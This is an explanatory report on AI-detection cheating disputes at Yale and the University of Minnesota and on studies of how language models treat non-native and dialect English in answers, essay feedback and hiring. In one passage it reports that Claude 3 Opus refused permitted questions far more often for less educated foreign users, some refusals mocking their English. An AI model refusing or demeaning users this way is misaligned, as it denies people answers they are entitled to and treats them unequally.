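Thierry Rignol, a French national, was taking Yale's Executive MBA when a teaching assistant became suspicious of his spring 2024 final exam, on which AI was banned. Rignol had submitted 30 pages, while most students wrote about 20, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* (2025). A professor ran the text through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI-written. The professor also cited an overlap between one of Rignol's answers and ChatGPT's, and his weak performance on the question where AI was least useful, as eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) recounts.

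Rignol denies using AI and argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native speakers. In his lawsuit, he claims that Yale's policies prohibit such tools for that reason, and that administrators pressed him to confess, one of them hinting at deportation. Yale says he ignored repeated requests for the original file. It had asked for a Word document, and Rignol did not explain until his hearing in November that he had used Apple Pages. The committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. After he appealed, it met again, found that he had used AI, and gave him an F.

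A federal judge refused in May 2025 to let Rignol return early. In November, Steele (2025) reported in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* that the judge had paused the exchange of evidence while considering Yale's request to dismiss the case. By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was still far from trial. GPTZero's clean result in the admissions study does not settle the matter, because Isley and colleagues used a later version on a different kind of text.

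Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, was accused of using AI on a written exam in August 2024. He denied it in a 35-page response. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the hearing panel unanimously found against him and expelled him. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony. It did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although the university had submitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objection. Yang lost his student visa because of the expulsion, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*.

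Yang argued that the graders were biased and the hearing unfair. He also filed a state complaint alleging national-origin discrimination, the Minnesota Daily reported. A federal court dismissed one of his suits in October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026. Some of his other cases were still open that month. The appeals court reviewed whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding and did not decide whether Yang had used AI.

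The admissions officers often guessed wrong, so the panel's trust in its graders deserves some caution. Professors who set an exam and know the subject may do better, but nobody measured how often these graders were right. Faculty in both cases also compared the answer with ChatGPT's, but honest answers to the same question overlap too, so a match is weak evidence unless the examiner knows how much overlap is normal. Hao describes a more careful version for standardised tests, in which examiners generate perhaps 200 AI essays for each question and look for substantial matches. This works only when there are few questions and the examiners know them in advance.

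### Drafts, keystrokes and oral checks

A version history is the simplest evidence a student can offer. Ardito cites a student who cleared her name in 2023 with drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically. Another student without such an easy defence had to pay for legal advice and a linguistics expert. Keeping drafts takes little effort, but a student must know to do it before being accused. Besides the drafts, NeurIPS required authors to mark the versions before and after AI editing and show that the AI had added no new substance. That suits an author who translated a finished argument and still has the original.

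Keystroke records give more detail about how a text was written. Hao explains that people pause, type in bursts and go back to change things, while pasted or copied-out text lacks that pattern. However, students lose some privacy because the software must record the whole writing session, and they may have to use a particular program. Second-language writers may also pause and revise differently, and someone who pastes in a translation of their own draft could appear to be cheating. Keystroke detectors therefore need their own tests for bias.

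In an oral check, a teacher asks the student to explain the argument. This tests whether the student understands the work, which matters more than who chose each word. But for a non-native speaker, it replaces a writing test with a speaking test, taken under suspicion and without time to revise. Extra time and questions sent in advance would reduce that disadvantage but make more work for staff.

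Hao also recommends pairing take-home essays with supervised writing so that instructors can compare the two. A language learner will write better English in a week with a dictionary than in an hour under supervision, so a difference in polish alone is not evidence of cheating.

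## How chatbots, essay scorers and hiring tools treat non-native and nonstandard English

Detectors are only one kind of tool that can disadvantage non-native writers. A chatbot might misunderstand unusual English, or it might understand the question but answer differently because of who the user seems to be. A model that grades essays or assesses job applicants might rate people lower because of how they write. These problems call for different remedies, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

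### Whether chatbots understand the question

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, had 124 native and non-native English speakers write 12,519 prompts. Each participant saw a task and the answer a model should give, then wrote a prompt to match. The team gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. No model had a much larger gap. GPT-4o did better with non-native writers on food reviews. It correctly inferred the intended rating for 84% of their reviews, compared with 77% for native speakers, whose ratings it more often overestimated. But most participants rated their own English at one of the top two levels of the European scale, so weaker writers might fare worse.

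Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, covered a wider range of fluency, though with artificial prompts. They took people's Chinese-language requests to chatbots and had a language model translate them into English at skill levels from 1 to 4, set separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5.

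Ratings rose by 0.04 to 0.14 points with each extra level of skill in one area, so the difference between the lowest level and the highest would be 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

Some of this gap probably comes from missing information rather than poor English. Content was one of the areas that mattered most, and the instructions for level 1 asked for vague or off-topic ideas. Any chatbot will have difficulty answering a vague request well, whatever the writer's first language. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. The model's ratings also correlated only moderately with human judges' ratings (0.55).

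The models rarely copied mistakes from the prompt into their answers, so a learner who asks in error-filled English for help with a letter will usually get clean English back. However, the answers tended to mirror the prompt's weak organization and limited vocabulary.

Speakers of nonstandard varieties can also get worse answers. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The software might turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Singaporean English lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 87.7% to 84.6%, the largest drop among the six varieties.

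The paper's main figure, a drop in accuracy of up to 20%, exaggerates the problem because it counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the small model Gemma 2B loses 21.6 percentage points on this measure when the questions are in Singaporean English. Across all questions, its accuracy is 34.1% in both versions, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. A model that often guesses will change many of its answers after any rewording.

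Still, the drops in accuracy for the better models were fairly consistent, and a few grammatical features caused much of the loss. Leaving out "is" or "are", using "y'all", and using "it" where standard English has "there" each accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions where that feature could occur, so developers could target these features in training.

The rewritten questions had higher perplexity than the originals, meaning their wording was harder to predict. The chatbots had trouble with this less predictable wording, whereas the detectors in the 2023 Stanford study flagged learners' essays with predictable wording.

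Models also tend to move users towards standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models tested favoured standard English when continuing a text that began in African American English. This might suit someone writing a cover letter, but not a novelist writing dialogue in African American English.

### Answers that depend on who the user seems to be

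Researchers can test whether a model treats users differently by asking it the same questions and changing only what it is told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. One invented user, Alexei, came from a small Russian village and described his English as "not fancy". The team tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

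All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the biography described a non-native speaker. On the science questions, the results depended heavily on the model and the user's education. The table shows accuracy in one experiment that compared users from the US and Iran.

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| US, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% |
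| Iran, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| US, less educated | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Iran, less educated | 69.3% | 95.4% |

Claude's accuracy fell sharply only for the user who was both foreign and less educated. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from highly educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it did not lack the knowledge.

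The biographies were close to caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that some chatbots have a memory feature that stores personal details from earlier conversations, so a user could reveal the same information gradually without meaning to affect later answers.

Reusens and colleagues found a clearer effect of labels when they told models whether each prompt came from a native or a non-native speaker. With the correct labels, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on objective tasks was 88% for native speakers and 63% for non-native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, accuracy fell to 63% for native speakers and rose to 87% for non-native speakers, so the label caused the drop rather than the speakers' English.

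The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it followed the instructions or their software could recognise it, so Sonnet's accuracy could have dropped even if it still knew the answers. It sometimes replied in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although the researchers had only told it to respond as if to a non-native speaker. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed with the labels.

Companies have since replaced these 2024 models several times, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations instead of invented biographies. They added a question to the end of 8,011 chatbot conversations by 1,396 people. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, government benefits, political facts and salaries, and the right answer did not depend on the user's identity. Llama 3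 70B and Qwen3 32B often answered differently depending on the user's ethnicity, gender, age or region of birth. In some subject areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between groups.

That share overstates how often ordinary answers would change, because for medicine and law the team chose questions on which the models were most uncertain. The evidence also doesn't fully support the title, since the earlier conversations differed in topic as well as style, and the models may have reacted to what people discussed rather than how they wrote. Kearney and colleagues did not compare native with non-native speakers, but their results make it plausible that a chatbot could pick up on a user's background without being given a biography.

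### Dialect and judgements about people

The best-known evidence that language models judge people by their English concerns native speakers who use African American English, a variety with its own grammar. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using prompts that did not mention race.

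They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. One of their texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". For a word *x* and *n* pairs of texts, the average difference is

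$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid a_i)}{p(x\mid s_i)}$$

where *a* is the African American English version and *s* the standard one. A score of zero means no difference on average, and a positive score means that the model associates the word more strongly with African American English. Because the two texts in a pair mean the same thing, the dialect must cause the difference. The team also ran the test on unmatched tweets, which are more realistic but differ in topic, and got similar results overall.

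The models had to match the writers of the texts to 84 occupations. They were less likely to associate speakers of African American English with any job, and the jobs they did choose tended to have lower prestige. Cook, soldier and guard were among the strongest associations, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the weakest. The link with prestige was real but weak, with the dialect scores explaining about 19% of the variation. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time.

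When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 chose flattering words such as "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, with no mention of race, it chose words such as "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training with human feedback had apparently taught models to avoid open racism without removing the underlying associations.

These results can't be assumed to hold for language learners. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against departures from standard English could explain the stereotypes, and concluded that it could not. A learner's missing article may therefore affect the models' output differently, or not at all.

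The closest evidence on second-language English comes from Nigeria, where most English speakers have another first language. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English, standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open-weight models to judge the speakers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Overall, the models linked African American English and Pidgin to more negative words than they did standard American English, but standard Nigerian English to fewer.

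This suggests that the models respond to how standard the English looks as well as to the speaker's nationality. But the evidence is weak because a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two Nigerian speakers then checked them. The standard Nigerian sentences also had lower perplexity than the American ones (46 against 71), so they may simply have been more polished.

The effects were also small. In the tenant test, the average score for negative words was 0.181 for Pidgin speakers, which makes such a word about 20% more likely. But positive words became more likely too, and in the roommate test "loud" and "quiet" rose by similar amounts. Changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue, shifted the scores almost as much as changing the dialect.

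The evidence for bias against African American English is stronger, because separate teams have found it with different methods. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three generally gave better ratings to the standard English versions. The gap was largest for traits close to language, such as articulateness and sophistication, and smallest for determination. Some of this may reflect the informality of the tweets, since the models were rating texts and not people.

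The gaps usually grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet at once. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger than when it rated each tweet separately. However, other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in the side-by-side test. The paper is from 2026, but its three main models date from 2024, and none of these experiments show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

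### Essay scores and feedback

An automated essay scorer learns to predict the marks that human raters would give. If it learned to penalise a particular group's English, it would score that group lower than human raters would. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) reported work at ETS that checked for this gap by race and ethnicity. They trained a small language model on 10,875 essays by US school students and tested it on 2,000 other essays.

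The machine's average score was slightly above the human average for every group. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations for Hispanic students and 0.15 for White students, which very slightly favoured Hispanic students. But on individual essays, the machine's scores matched human raters' scores less closely for Hispanic students (0.811, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for White students (0.836). A group's average can therefore look fair even when its essays are scored too high or too low more often, or by larger amounts.

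These figures are only indirect evidence about non-native writers. Many Hispanic students in the US grew up speaking English, and ETS did not report results for English-language learners (ELLs) separately. The comparison also treats human raters' scores as correct, so it cannot detect a bias that the machine shares with them.

Written feedback may be a bigger problem than scores. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o, comment on 600 essays by US eighth-graders in *Marked Pedagogies*. The models commented on each essay twice, once without information about the student and once with a note that the student was an English language learner (ELL).

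With the English language learner (ELL) label, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and vocabulary and less about evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. The 20 words most typical of ELL feedback made up 4.9% of the comments without the label and 8.7% with it, an increase of 78%. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers had picked those words for being more common in the ELL feedback. The 78% therefore shows how large the shift was but isn't separate proof that it happened.

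Some extra help with language is reasonable, especially since the models were instructed to address the student's needs. But a learner who gets only grammar corrections has less chance to improve an argument. The label "Hispanic" also led to more comments about correct English, although it doesn't indicate a student's first language. Leaving such labels out of the prompt is an easy first step. Another is to ask for a fixed number of comments on the argument, which would also help students whose names or writing reveal their background.

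### Measured and feared effects in hiring

Employers could use language models to read applications, rank candidates or suggest salaries, and in each case the biases described above could affect someone's income. But the experiments measured how models respond to researchers' prompts, not who gets hired. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets, which are relevant to employers who screen social media posts but are very different from résumés. Most applicants write their résumés in standard English, whatever dialect they speak at home.

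Kearney and colleagues tested salary advice, which comes closer to a real decision. They gave the models a job title, a location, and the applicant's education and experience, and asked for a starting salary. When qualifications were the same, the models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men, with differences in the hundreds of dollars. These differences could affect people who use chatbots to prepare for negotiations, but the experiment did not test whether employers or applicants would follow the advice.

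A recruiter who asks a model to rank several applications in one prompt could get a more biased result than one who has it score each application separately, if the side-by-side effect that Kondapally and colleagues found also applies to hiring. That is still a guess, because real applicants differ in experience and skills, which might outweigh small differences in language. But separate scoring is easy, and an employer could test it by submitting the same application in two versions of English.

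Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits but widened it for others, and the results were no more reliable when the model compared tweets side by side. Employers should therefore not assume that a vendor's fairness training has solved the problem.

Automated interviews add speech recognition to the process. Abdullah and Orji cite a 2017 study by Tatman in which the software made more errors with Scottish speakers. If an interview tool grades a faulty transcript, the applicant may lose marks for words they never said. A fairer grading model would not fix this, because the error occurs before grading. Tatman measured transcription errors, not hiring decisions, and speech recognition has changed a great deal since 2017, so new studies are needed to measure the current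 risk. Letting applicants correct the transcript would reduce it.

AI can also help non-native applicants. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom repeated a user's mistakes, so a person with weak written English can get a cover letter with few errors. Readers may hold AI writing against an applicant, as they apparently did with the master's applications, but employers may be less suspicious than admissions officers, particularly when they are not hiring for writing skill.
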